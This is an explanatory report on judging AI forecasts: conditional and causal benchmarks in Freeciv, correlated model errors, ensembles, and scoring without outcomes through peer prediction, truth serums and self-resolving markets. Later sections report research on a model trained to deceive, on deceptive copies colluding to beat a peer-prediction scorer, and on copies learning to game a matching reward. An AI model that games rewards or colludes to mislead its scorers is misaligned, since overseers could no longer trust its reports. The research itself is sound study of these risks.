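In a computer game, researchers can observe what happens both with and without the condition. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) uses *Freeciv*, a game in which several civilizations build cities, develop technology and fight each other. The forecaster gets a written report on the game at turn 60, with tables of each civilization's money, cities and technologies, and predicts events between turns 90 and 270. For a causal question, the researchers copy the saved game, change one thing, let the computer play on and score the forecast against the result. In their pilots, they changed a civilization's government to a republic or gave it 500 gold.

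Because the researchers make the change themselves, nothing else in the game could have caused it. Outcomes still vary by chance, so measuring an effect takes many replays. Suppose a civilization's treasury passes some threshold in 55 of 100 replays with the change to a republic and 40 of 100 without it. The estimated effect is 15 percentage points, with a standard error of 7. With 400 replays of each version, the standard error falls to 3.5. Lee and colleagues propose scoring forecasts against such frequencies in future, but their current benchmark scores each forecast against a single continuation.

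Lee and colleagues also tested whether conditional wording by itself makes a model's forecasts worse. Claude Opus 4.5 had a Brier score of 0.165 on questions with a condition that changed nothing, almost the same as its 0.169 with ordinary wording. On the questions about becoming a republic, it scored 0.360, worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. This suggests that its errors came from misjudging the effects of becoming a republic rather than from the conditional wording. Lee and colleagues describe these pilots as demonstrations too small to settle much.

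*CivWorldBench* (2026), a larger benchmark built on the same game, has 475 worlds and 18,499 prompts. It compares replays that include a real change, a placebo or no change, and repeats them to measure the effect of luck. The models that best predicted which events go together were not consistently the best at predicting the effects of a change. This is direct evidence against judging a system's causal forecasts by its record on ordinary or conditional questions.

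Forecasting accuracy in *Freeciv* may not carry over to real policy. The game has fixed rules and its computer players follow simple programs, whereas real people may respond to a policy in new ways. Across 30 models, the rank correlation between Brier scores on Lee and colleagues' benchmark and on ForecastBench's real-world data questions was only 0.43. Alexander argues that the game could still show how much accuracy systems lose when they move from ordinary questions to conditional and causal ones, even if all three kinds are harder in the real world.

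### Checking conditional forecasts against ordinary ones

A recipient can check whether a system's conditional forecasts fit its ordinary forecast, even though she can't replay the real world. They fit in the stimulus example, where their average, weighted by the chances of the stimulus passing or failing, is 0.2 × 46% + 0.8 × 12.5% = 19.2%.

The check is weak when the condition is unlikely. Opus 5's figures for the pause imply an ordinary forecast of 0.015 × 62% + 0.985 × 8% = 8.8%. With 0% in place of 62%, the total would have been 7.9%. Many systems vary randomly by more than that between runs, so the check could hardly have detected even a very large error in the 62%.

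The recipient should not apply this check to causal forecasts either. With the same weights, the correct causal figures for the stimulus, 15.2% and 22.4%, average to 21.0%, not 19.2%. If a system's answers to a causal question fit its ordinary forecast perfectly, it may have answered the conditional question instead.

The forecasts should come from separate runs, as with other consistency checks. FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios* explains that its product forecasts both branches together to keep them coherent. This makes the forecasts easier to use, but their agreement results from the product's design and isn't evidence of accuracy.

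### How AI systems do on conditional questions

Nobody has published a good measurement of how well current AI systems answer real-world conditional questions. In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions, and the systems seemed not to fully understand conditional questions. Experts who spoke to Alexander in November 2026 expected gradual improvement. They thought AI was still worse than the best superforecasters at conditional questions, and would not guess how it compared with an average smart person. The institute expects results from a new benchmark within a few months.

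In its rationale about the pause, Opus 5 clearly explained why the law and the damage would go together, which suggests that the newest models understand the concept better. That is only one example, and it concerns understanding rather than accuracy. For now, a recipient should trust a conditional forecast less than an ordinary one from the same system. If she needs to know what a decision would cause, she should ask for the forecast under each likely background condition and check whether the option looks better in all of them. The stimulus, for example, looks better whether the banks are troubled or healthy.

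## Measuring how independent agreeing forecasters are

A recipient who is unsure about one AI system's answer can ask other systems the same question. Suppose ten systems all give about a 30% chance of a recession. Their agreement is good evidence that the figure is roughly right if they reached it independently, but it amounts to little more than one opinion if they all relied on the same newspaper article. To decide how much the agreement should count, the recipient needs to know how strongly the systems tend to make the same mistakes.

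### What ten opinions are worth

A forecaster's mistake on a question is the gap between her forecast and the right probability. Suppose that n forecasters make mistakes that average zero over many questions, that each one's mistakes have variance s², and that every pair of forecasters has the same correlation r. The variance of their average comes from n variances of s² and n(n − 1) covariances of r × s²:

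variance of the average = [n s² + n(n − 1) r s²] / n² = s² × [1 + (n − 1) r] / n.

For independent forecasters, r is zero and the variance is s²/n. The correlated group is therefore worth as much as

n / (1 + (n − 1) r)

independent forecasters, which is its effective number. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, made the general point that several dependent sources together provide only as much information as a smaller number of independent ones.

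| Correlation | 3 forecasters | 10 forecasters | 100 forecasters | Limit (1/r) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.07 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.11 |

If forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, averaging ten forecasts reduces error as much as averaging 1.8 independent ones, and adding more forecasters can't raise that number above 2. If each forecaster is typically wrong by 20 percentage points, the average of the ten is typically wrong by about 15. It would be wrong by about 6 if their errors were independent.

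The same variance can be written as r s² + (1 − r) s²/n. The first term comes from errors the forecasters share, perhaps because they all trust a poll that missed rural voters, and adding more forecasters does not reduce it. The second term comes from individual errors, such as one system misreading a table, and it shrinks as the group grows.

The correlation also leaves out any constant bias the systems share. If all ten systems are 10 points too high on every question, their average is also 10 points too high, but the correlation is unaffected because it measures only how their mistakes vary together around their means.

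### Testing the formula on COVID-19 forecasts

An ensemble is a single forecast made by combining several. During the pandemic, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used an ensemble of 28 models to forecast deaths. Dudley and Eisenberg (2026), in *Not All Accuracy Is Equal*, compare the errors of the ensemble and its models with those of a baseline that repeats the latest figure. The median model's error was 13% smaller than the baseline's, the best model's was 33% smaller and the ensemble's was 34% smaller.

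Dudley and Eisenberg calculate that averaging 28 unbiased, independent models would have cut the error by 97%, even if each model beat the baseline by only 5%. The correct figure is 82%. They divide the typical error by 28, but averaging divides the variance by 28, so the typical error falls by a factor of √28, or about 5.3.

The actual gain was still far smaller, and correlation can explain why. Among a subset of models that forecast COVID-19 cases, the average error correlation was 0.60. Putting that figure and the median model's relative error of 0.87 into the formula gives

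0.87 × √(0.60 + 0.40/28) = 0.68,

a gain of 32%, close to the 34% observed. The match is partly luck, since the correlation comes from forecasts of cases and the gain from forecasts of deaths. But if 0.60 is about right, the 28 models were worth only 1.6 independent ones. The ensemble was still useful, because nobody knew in advance which model would turn out best.

### How often AI models make the same mistakes

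*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong answers. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On a second set of questions, most of which had ten options, 349 models were compared, and pairs that were both wrong matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. Models from the same company shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs, so a recipient who consults only the best models may get less variety than she expects.

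Random choice is a low baseline for how often two models' wrong answers should match, because one wrong answer is often more plausible than the others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a better baseline, estimating from other models' answers how often two wrong answers to a particular question would match. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) corrects for accuracy instead, since two models that are each right 90% of the time must agree on at least 80% of questions. These corrections help show whether two models are unusually alike. But a recipient who counts votes will still be misled when every model gives the same plausible wrong answer.

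*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports how GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro did on 568 Metaculus forecasting questions that resolved between 2019 and 2025. The models saw each question and its background but couldn't search the web. Spiro defined a model's error as its probability minus the outcome (1 or 0) and found that the models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77. The correlation was 0.78 after removing the 27% of questions whose outcomes the models had probably memorized. Spiro compares the 0.77 with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among people, and concludes that the three models are effectively one forecaster with noise added, worth about 1.3 independent forecasters (the formula gives 1.2).

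### Why the figure of 0.77 is too high

Two forecasters who always answer 50% have errors of −0.5 when the event happens and +0.5 when it doesn't, so their errors have a correlation of 1. If every question is about a coin toss, neither has made a mistake. Their errors match because both forecasters face the same outcomes.

Two forecasters' errors can be strongly correlated even when their forecasts differ and they misjudge the chances independently. Suppose two people forecast tosses of a fair coin, and each typically misjudges the chance of heads by 10 percentage points, independently of the other. Their misjudgments each have a variance of 0.1² = 0.01, and the randomness of the toss adds a shared variance of 0.25 to both people's errors. The correlation between their errors is therefore 0.25/(0.25 + 0.01) = 0.96.

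Spiro's own figures allow a rough correction. The Metaculus community had a Brier score of 0.084 on the same questions. If its forecasts were close to the right probabilities, nearly all of that 0.084 was luck. The models' errors had an average variance of about 0.162, so luck alone would give them a correlation of 0.084/0.162, or about 0.5, even if their mistakes were independent. The rest of the calculation is:

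- covariance of the models' errors: 0.77 × 0.162 = 0.125
- part due to shared mistakes: 0.125 − 0.084 = 0.041
- variance of each model's mistakes: 0.162 − 0.084 = 0.078
- correlation of the mistakes: 0.041/0.078, or about 0.5

With a correlation of about 0.5, the three models are worth about 1.5 independent forecasters. The community made mistakes too, so luck accounts for somewhat less than 0.084, and the true correlation is probably above 0.5. Some of that correlation must come from the test itself, because the three models had no web search and so all lacked the same news.

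The comparison with people is also flawed. Good human forecasters would also have highly correlated errors on these questions. If their mistakes were independent and had a variance of 0.03, the correlation of their errors would be 0.084/(0.084 + 0.03) = 0.74, almost the same as the models'. According to Duke Fuqua's *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?*, the paper that Spiro cites for the human figures used economists' forecasts of economic indicators, which are quantities rather than yes-or-no events. A fair comparison would give people and models the same questions.

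Spiro's evidence of shared bias is stronger. All three models overestimated the chance of a yes answer, by 12, 7 and 14 points on average, so averaging their forecasts would still leave an overestimate of 11 points.

### What to measure instead

For a simple average p̄ of several forecasts p_i and an outcome y, the following is always true:

(p̄ − y)² = average of (p_i − y)² − average of (p_i − p̄)².

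The squared error of an ensemble's mean forecast equals its members' average squared error minus their disagreement, which is the average squared distance of their forecasts from the mean. Suppose three forecasters give 50%, 60% and 70%, and the event happens. Their squared errors are 0.25, 0.16 and 0.09, which average 0.167. Their disagreement is (0.01 + 0 + 0.01)/3 = 0.007, so the ensemble's squared error is 0.160. The ensemble's Brier score is therefore never worse than its members' average score, though it can be worse than the best member's.

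The disagreement term exactly equals the improvement from averaging the forecasts. It doesn't include the outcome, so luck can't distort it. For Spiro's three models, the term is about 0.026. Their average forecast would score about 0.150, compared with 0.175 for a typical one of the three and 0.084 for the community.

To measure shared mistakes as well, the recipient needs a good estimate of the correct probability. She can take past questions with a well-informed market price that none of the systems saw, subtract the price from each system's forecast, and correlate the differences between systems. Any error in the price affects every system's difference equally, so the correlation will still be somewhat too high. Replaying a *Freeciv* game hundreds of times would give nearly exact probabilities, but only for events in the game.

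Questions about known quantities avoid the problem of luck. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) collected 2.5 million answers from 15 small open-weight models to questions requiring rough numerical estimates. Errors in two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.91, so thirty answers from one model were worth 1.1 independent ones. The correlation between different models was 0.59, so thirty answers were worth 1.65 independent ones. Averaging thirty answers from one model typically cut its error by 1.7%, whereas averaging unbiased and independent answers would have cut it by at least 74%.

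Repeated runs help more when a system's answers vary a lot, as GPT-5.1's did in Yuan and colleagues' tests. But more runs of one system can remove only the noise in that system's answers.

### Which forecasters improve a group

A weaker forecaster can improve a group's average more than a stronger one if her errors are less correlated with the group's. Suppose one forecaster's errors have a variance of 0.04. Averaging her forecasts with those of an equally good forecaster whose errors have a correlation of 0.9 with hers lowers the variance only to 0.038. Averaging them instead with those of a worse forecaster, whose errors have a variance of 0.06 but no correlation with hers, lowers it to (0.04 + 0.06)/4 = 0.025.

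Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, looked for this effect in five models on 113 questions from a 2025 Metaculus tournament. The researchers work at the forecasting company Mantic. They gave all the models the same research and tried every way of dividing five forecasts among them, with at most three from any one model. The best combination had two forecasts from a model the researchers had trained and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. They then removed each model in turn and found the best combination without it.

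| Model removed | Loss (0 = always 50%, 100 = perfect) |
|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 1.7 points |
| Mantic's own model | 0.6 points |
| GPT-5 | Under 0.1 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Under 0.1 points |

Grok 4 ranked third in accuracy on its own, but its forecasts differed more from those of the other leading models. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro gave such similar forecasts that either could nearly replace the other. This method measures a forecaster's contribution directly, without estimating correlations. However, Aitchison and colleagues chose the best team on the same 113 questions they used to score it and gave no margins of error, so a 1.7-point gap could be partly due to chance.

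Adding forecasters can also make a group less accurate, as Metaculus's contests show. In spring 2026, Metaculus found that the top bot alone trailed the professionals by 4.51 points, while teams of the best two to ten bots trailed by about 2 points. Accuracy then fell as teams grew from ten bots to about 50. Wilson reports that in the summer contest, every team of 30 or more bots, including the team of all 274, did worse than the team of the top ten.

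Correlation alone can't explain this decline, because in the formula, adding an equally good forecaster never increases the variance, however similar she is to the rest. The later bots were less accurate, and many were near-copies. Metaculus itself ran over 60 of the 173 bots in the spring contest, almost all with the same prompt. It combines yes-or-no forecasts by taking the median, which a large group of similar bots can easily determine. A recipient will probably do better with a few accurate systems that often disagree than with every system she can find.

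### Forecasters who have seen the same price

Even very different models will agree if they all copy the same number. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger examined why GPT-4.5 led newer models on ForecastBench's market questions. Its forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices in its prompts. It gave the exact price on 26 of 122 questions, and the median difference between its forecast and the price was half a percentage point. Dominus checked 531 sets of forecasts and found that 77 had correlations above 0.95 with market prices. The superforecasters saw prices too, and one wrote that the current price of 36% seemed about right.

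A good forecaster should often be close to a good price, so a close match doesn't prove copying. Good Judgment points out that nobody has explored whether the top systems forecast independently or repackage market prices. A recipient can test this by altering the price given to the system, as with the strike ballot. If she changes it from 36% to 56% and the forecast rises by 18 points, the system gives the price about 90% of the weight.

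Suppose ten systems all do this, and their own views range from 10% to 80%. If the price is 36%, their forecasts will range only from 33% to 40%. The recipient will see close agreement among systems that disagree widely, and if the price is wrong, all ten forecasts will be wrong in the same direction.

### Getting agreement that means something

Agreement is more informative if the recipient sets up the forecasts with independence in mind:

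1. Choose accurate models from different companies that have often disagreed on earlier questions.
2. Have each one gather its own evidence, or give each one different documents.
3. Hide market prices and other people's forecasts.
4. Ask in separate chats, average several runs of each model, and record every forecast before sharing any.
5. Compare the reasons and sources as well as the numbers.

Adding a human forecaster may add less variety than the recipient hopes. Spiro found that the models most overestimated the chance of a yes on largely the same topics where people had done so before ChatGPT existed. This comparison covered only five topics, so it is weak evidence, but people and AI systems also made the same mistake about the Millennium Prize Problems.

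Giving each system different evidence will probably make its own forecast worse, because it has less information. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) reports that doing so prevents herding and leads to more substantial revisions when the systems later share information. It recommends reporting how different the models are and how much their evidence overlaps when testing a group of AI forecasters.

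The fourth step matters because language models follow one another readily. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), models made recommendations after seeing what others had recommended. Weak cues moved them about nine times as far from their independent judgement as similar cues had moved people in an earlier music experiment, and strong cues moved them about four times as far. These ratios are rough because the two experiments used different materials. Paying forecasters for agreeing also gives them a reason to follow each other.

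Discussion can help once the forecasts are on record. *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025) found that it improved accuracy by about 4% in groups of different models, but not in groups of three copies of one model. The improvement was statistically significant only when all the models had the same information, so it is unclear how well discussion works when systems start with separate evidence. The recipient should judge agreement by the forecasts made before discussion. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's tests, three rounds of debate reduced the spread of answers by 93% but left the shared error almost unchanged.

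Comparing forecasters' reasons can change the forecast itself. Suppose strikes follow 20% of similar disputes, and two systems each give a 33% chance of a strike. If both cite the same union ballot, which doubles the odds from 1:4 to 2:4, the recipient has one piece of evidence and should stay at 33%. If one cites the ballot and the other cites the failure of pay talks, which also doubles the odds, and the two signs are independent, the combined odds are 4:4 and her forecast should be 50%. If such ballots usually result from failed talks, the right figure is between 33% and 50%.

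### When disagreement is more informative

The identity for an ensemble's error still holds if the outcome is replaced by any other number, including the unknown right probability. The forecasters' average squared mistake therefore can't be smaller than their disagreement. If three systems give 20%, 50% and 80%, their disagreement is (0.09 + 0 + 0.09)/3 = 0.06. Their typical mistake is at least the square root of this, or 24 points, whatever the right probability is. The recipient can work this out before the event. If all three give 50%, their disagreement is zero, so the calculation shows only that their typical mistake is at least zero.

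When two systems agree or disagree, how much someone checking a forecast should change her mind depends on how alike the systems are. In this invented example, she initially gives a forecast a 50% chance of being good, then checks whether a second system's forecast is within 10 points of it.

| | Good forecasts that pass | Bad forecasts that pass | Chance of good after agreement | Chance of good after disagreement |
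|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar systems | 80% | 60% | 57% | 33% |
| Independent systems | 80% | 20% | 80% | 20% |

Agreement and disagreement are equally informative when the systems are independent. But similar systems would often have agreed anyway, so their agreement raises her confidence by only 7 points, while their disagreement lowers it by 17.

When similar systems disagree by more than their usual variation between runs, one of them has often found something that the others missed. Suppose nine systems give a 30% chance of a recession and a tenth gives 60%, for an average of 33%. If only the tenth found this morning's much worse employment figures, the person using the forecasts should give those figures to the other nine and ask them again.

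## Scoring forecasters against one another before the outcome

Some questions resolve too late for anyone to reward a good forecast, or never resolve. A forecaster who gives a 3% chance of a catastrophe by 2100 won't live to see her score, and nobody can count the lives that a rejected policy would have saved. Without a score, forecasters have less reason to work hard or report honestly, and developers have nothing to train an AI system on. *Improving judgments of existential risk* (2022) therefore proposes supplementing ordinary accuracy scores with scores for predicting other forecasters' judgements.

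Another person's forecast can sometimes replace the outcome when scoring a forecaster. If the other person will learn everything the forecaster knows and more, her best guess of their probability is her own probability, just as her best guess of her own next forecast is her current one. She should therefore report what she believes, whether her Brier score will be computed against the outcome or the other forecast. But if the other person won't learn what she knows, scoring her against their forecast rewards her for ignoring that information.

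### Predicting another person's report

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, devised peer prediction, a method for cases such as product reviews. In their example, half of all products are good. Buyers like a good product 85% of the time and a bad one 45% of the time. A buyer who dislikes a product should suspect that it is bad, but the next buyer still has a 54% chance of liking it. If the website pays her for matching the next review, she can expect to earn more by falsely saying that she liked the product.

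With peer prediction, the website turns her review into a forecast of the next one. It calculates a 54% chance that the next buyer will be happy if her review is negative, and 71% if it is positive. It then applies a proper scoring rule to that forecast. With the logarithmic score, an unhappy buyer can expect:

- if she is honest: 0.54 × log 0.54 + 0.46 × log 0.46 = −0.69
- if she lies: 0.54 × log 0.71 + 0.46 × log 0.29 = −0.75

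A buyer's best strategy is to review honestly if she expects the next buyer to be honest and she and the website agree on the starting figures. A website with many old reviews can estimate those figures, but nobody has comparable data on how often experts forecasting 2100 find misleading evidence.

Lying can also be stable. If all buyers post positive reviews whatever they think, each scores log 0.71 = −0.34, and anyone who posts a negative one instead scores −0.62. If all buyers are honest, they average −0.63, so in this example everyone scores higher by giving the same uninformative answer.

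### Rewarding surprisingly common answers

The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, works without the starting figures. Each respondent gives her own answer and predicts what share of people will give each answer. The main part of her score is the logarithm of a ratio, the actual share who gave her answer divided by the geometric mean of the predicted shares for that answer. A second part rewards accurate predictions.

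Suppose many buyers honestly review a bad product from the previous example. Happy buyers predict that 71% of reviews will be positive, and unhappy ones predict 54%.

| Review | Average prediction | Actual share | Main score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 60.9% | 45% | −0.30 |
| Negative | 37.5% | 55% | +0.38 |

Honest reviews score higher on average because a rational buyer treats her own experience as evidence about other people's. She therefore expects her opinion to be more common than respondents predict on average. An unhappy buyer can't be sure that the product is bad, but she can expect to score +0.15 for a negative review and −0.19 for a positive one. This requires many respondents who start from the same beliefs, update them rationally and expect each other to be honest. Their experiences must also be independent of each other, given the product's quality.

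*Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* reports tests in which people said which brand names and scientific terms they recognised. A third of the items were made up, and the scoring heavily penalised people who claimed to recognise them. Paying people by their scores made them more truthful. However, people know whether they have heard of a brand, while a forecaster can report her opinion honestly and still be wrong.

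### Predicting a skilled group's median

In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) recruit forecasters with strong records and divide them into two groups that can't communicate. Each forecaster earns more the closer her forecast is to the other group's median. If she expects the other group to research the question carefully, her best strategy is to do the same.

In one example, Anna, Bob and Charlie each estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize only if all three agree. They can say zero without any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Agreement on any of these numbers is stable, because no one gains by changing their answer if the other two keep theirs. If Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the serious modelling, only 500 million is stable, assuming careful work leads everyone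 to the same number.

A forecaster with unusual evidence may score better by hiding it. Suppose she has read an untranslated article that raises her probability from 5% to 20%. If nobody in the other group will find it, she scores best by reporting 5%. Karger and colleagues recommend large groups that share information internally. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰ = 0.5%, and she should report 19.9%. But if all 50 rely on the same search engine and it doesn't list the article, the size of the group doesn't help.

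Karger and colleagues tested the method in June 2021 on ten quantities that would be known by the end of the month, such as oil prices, temperatures and COVID-19 cases. They randomly assigned 1,284 online participants to three groups and offered each group five $100 prizes. One group competed on accuracy, another competed on closeness to the forecasts of a panel of 17 superforecasters, and the third received its prizes by lottery. The table shows each group's median error in standard deviations from the lottery group's average, where lower values mean more accurate forecasts.

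| Group | People | Error of central estimates | Error across all percentiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Scored on the outcome | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Scored on the panel | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

On the main measure, the two scored groups were almost equally accurate (p = 0.40), and both did better than the lottery group. On the second measure, which also covered the forecasters' estimates of the extremes, people scored on the panel did significantly worse than those scored on the outcome (p = 0.03).

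This is good evidence that people will work to predict a skilled panel's forecasts. But the panel's members had a reason to be accurate because their own prizes depended on the real outcomes, and nobody has that incentive on a question that never resolves.

The second study used reciprocal scoring for such questions. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters estimated American COVID-19 deaths with and without 13 policies or combinations of policies. They assumed that each policy would start immediately, which avoids confounding by the reasons for adopting it. The teams ranked the policies similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.83. They expected a combination of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order to save the most lives, over 40,000 that year.

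The forecasters agreed with one another but badly underestimated the epidemic. Their pooled median forecast for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, but almost 379,000 people died. For 2021 they forecast about 110,000 deaths, but almost 317,000 people had died by late September. The scoring method may not have caused the error, since other projections for 2020 were similar. Later research supported some of the policy rankings, such as the low value of banning gatherings of more than 50 people, but several studies found only weak evidence for stay-at-home orders. In an anonymous survey, 7 of 19 forecasters admitted sometimes reporting something other than their exact beliefs, though they estimated the average difference at only 15%.

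### Settling a market on its last forecast

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, propose a market that needs no outcome:

1. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and add their own.
2. After each forecast, a random draw decides whether the market ends.
3. The last forecast stands in for the outcome.
4. The organiser pays each forecaster for how much she improved on the forecast before hers, and gives the last few a flat fee.

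If the previous forecast was p, hers is q and the last is r, her payment is

r × log(q/p) + (1 − r) × log((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

Suppose a forecaster raises the forecast from 20% to 40%. She earns 0.20 if the final forecast is 50%, but loses 0.09 if it returns to 20%.

She may be tempted to exaggerate because later forecasters will see her number and may believe it. The remedy is to have enough later forecasters with independent evidence to outweigh her influence. If their evidence is as informative as the buyers' experiences in the first example, 31 later forecasters are enough to guarantee honesty under the paper's formula. The guarantee also requires that everyone be rational, start from the same beliefs and expect the others to be honest, and that one forecaster's evidence reveal nothing about another's once the true answer is known.

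Under this method, it is still stable for everyone to give the same uninformative answer, but doing so no longer earns the scored forecasters anything, because repeating the first forecast does not improve on it.

Srinivasan and colleagues prove these results but do not test the market on people, and they describe the evidence on similar methods as limited and mixed. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) doubts that an ordinary market could work if it paid traders according to its own final price, because nothing would tie that price to reality. It describes a market that correctly predicted whether scientific findings would replicate in 75% of cases. The replications took so long that the organisers eventually paid traders according to the final prices. But the traders had expected to be paid according to the replication results, so the market's accuracy is not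 evidence that self-resolving markets work.

### Trials with language models

In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) scored and trained language models using a form of peer prediction that doesn't require knowing the correct answer. A small "expert" model estimates how likely one model's answer is before and after seeing another model's answer. That other model scores well if its answer makes the first model's answer easier to predict.

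The researchers tested this on about 37,000 exam-type questions. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to deceive, then retrained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores. The retraining restored most of its lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters. The method also often identified deception. Across pairings of expert and participant, an honest model outscored a deceptive copy of itself on 44% to 81% of questions (chance would be 50%).

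The scores were much less useful in some subjects. Their correlation with accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Forecasts of politics or war depend heavily on knowledge and judgement, so the scores may not work as well for them as they did in mathematics.

Qiu and colleagues also tested groups of four copies of one model, telling some copies to deceive. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, a single deceiver scored worse than the honest copies, but two or three deceivers scored better. A 360-million-parameter expert resisted deception better, though results were mixed with three deceivers. The researchers suggest that a weak expert has to rely more on the answers it sees, so a misleading answer is penalized more.

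*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) uses the Bayesian truth serum score as a training reward, aiming to make a model less likely to tell users what they want to hear.

### Why copies of one model can agree on anything

People usually have to communicate to collude, but copies of an AI model may not need to, because the same training and prompt tend to produce the same answer. If a developer rewards two copies for matching, both can get the full reward by answering 50% to every question or by repeating the first percentage in the prompt. Training reinforces whatever earns the reward, so the copies can learn to do this without intending to cheat.

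The Bayesian truth serum doesn't solve the problem of copies of one model sharing a false belief. Separate answers from the model can be independent draws from its usual range of answers, which may satisfy the method's mathematical conditions. But honest reports then reveal only what the model tends to believe, so every copy can honestly report the same false belief.

In a self-resolving market, copies can also count the same evidence repeatedly. Suppose the forecast starts at 20% and one copy reads an article that justifies 40%. A second copy reads the same article, mistakes the first copy's forecast for independent evidence and moves to 64%. A third does the same and moves to 83%. If the market ends there, the first two copies earn money for moving the forecast towards 83%, although their combined evidence supports only 40%.

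Using different models helps only if their evidence and mistakes differ. The guarantee of honesty above requires 31 later forecasters with independent evidence. But in the tests in the previous section, thirty answers from different small models were worth fewer than two independent answers.

### Safeguards

Researchers have proposed several ways to make collusion harder. Karger and colleagues suggest keeping team membership anonymous, using more than two teams, and having outside judges rate the forecasters' reasoning. Anonymity won't stop copies of one model from agreeing, because they don't need to find each other. Srinivasan and colleagues suggest ending the market with trusted forecasters, or scoring each of two separate markets against the other. Qiu and colleagues prove that a large and varied pool of participants and experts makes honesty nearly optimal, even when their starting beliefs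 differ. Their proof covers only a participant who deceives alone, and they leave the problem of protecting against collusion open.

If a question will eventually resolve, the organiser can hold back part of the payment until it does. Suppose the forecaster with the untranslated article believes the probability is 20% and expects the other group to say 5%. If half her payment depends on her squared distance from the group's median and half on her Brier score, she does best by reporting 12.5%. Delaying part of the payment therefore weakens her incentive to conform but doesn't remove it.

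A recipient can also test the scoring method on past questions. She can run it without using their answers, then check whether it ranks the systems in the same order as their Brier scores. If the rankings differ, she has no reason to trust the method's ranking on questions about 2100. Even if they match, she has to judge whether the systems are likely to share more mistakes about the distant future than about last month.

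## Combining the checks into a degree of trust

A company buys an essential part from a single factory. An AI system estimates a 20% chance that the factory will stop deliveries for at least a month in the next two years. It recommends a stockpile costing $1.5 million, which it estimates would save $10 million if that happened. In the past, 8% of similar factories had such a stoppage within two years. All figures are illustrative.

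The manager making the decision starts by giving the forecast a 50% chance of being good, meaning its method would beat the historical frequency over several hundred similar questions. She will use 20% if the forecast is good and 8% if it isn't, so her own probability is 14%. This is simplified, because a method that beats the historical frequency overall can still be far off on one question.

### Multiplying the ratios

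She runs four checks on the forecast, and it passes all of them:

- **Backtest.** The system clearly beat the historical frequency on 400 past questions. She thinks 80% of good methods and 20% of bad ones would do this, a diagnostic ratio of 4. But those questions resolved within three months, and a method that is bad at two-year questions may be good at shorter ones. She therefore raises the 20% to 40%, which halves the ratio.
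- **Consistency.** She averages five runs on each of ten related questions and finds no contradiction larger than the noise.
- **Audit.** The sources exist, the stated reasons lead to about 20%, and the forecast falls when she replaces the factory's poor safety record with a good one.
- **Agreement.** Two other companies' systems, which haven't seen the 20%, give 17% and 24%.

| Check | Good forecasts that pass | Bad forecasts that pass | Ratio |
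|---|---|---|---|
| Backtest, allowing for the longer horizon | 80% | 40% | 2.0 |
| Consistency | 90% | 60% | 1.5 |
| Audit | 75% | 50% | 1.5 |
| Agreement | 80% | 40% | 2.0 |

The ratios multiply to 9, which raises her trust from 50% to 90% and her probability of a stoppage to 18.8%. If the other systems had disagreed, the last ratio would have been 20%/60%, or 0.33. The product would then have been 1.5 and her trust 60%.

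The $10 million is a separate causal estimate, so it needs its own total. It comes from comparing companies with and without stockpiles during earlier stoppages. As a placebo test, the manager compares the same companies in years without stoppages and finds no difference. If 80% of good estimates and 50% of bad ones would pass this test, the ratio is 1.6, and the chance that the estimate is good rises from 50% to 62%. She thinks the saving would be $6 million if the estimate is bad, so she expects a saving of about $8.46 million.

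A tester could estimate some of these ratios from data. For consistency, she would run the check on many systems with known records, then compare the pass rates of those that beat the historical frequency and those that didn't. The same method works for agreement. For causal estimates, the comparisons with drug trials, where control outcomes had a ratio of about 1, suggest that 1.6 is too high. Nobody has comparable data on audits, or on how well a three-month record carries over to two years, so those figures remain judgements.

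### When one strength passes several checks

Multiplying the ratios assumes that a bad forecast is no more likely to pass one check if it has passed another. This is doubtful when one strong model produces the whole forecast. Such a model avoids contradictions, writes careful rationales, does well on short-term questions and often agrees with other strong models, even if it is poor at judging factories two years ahead.

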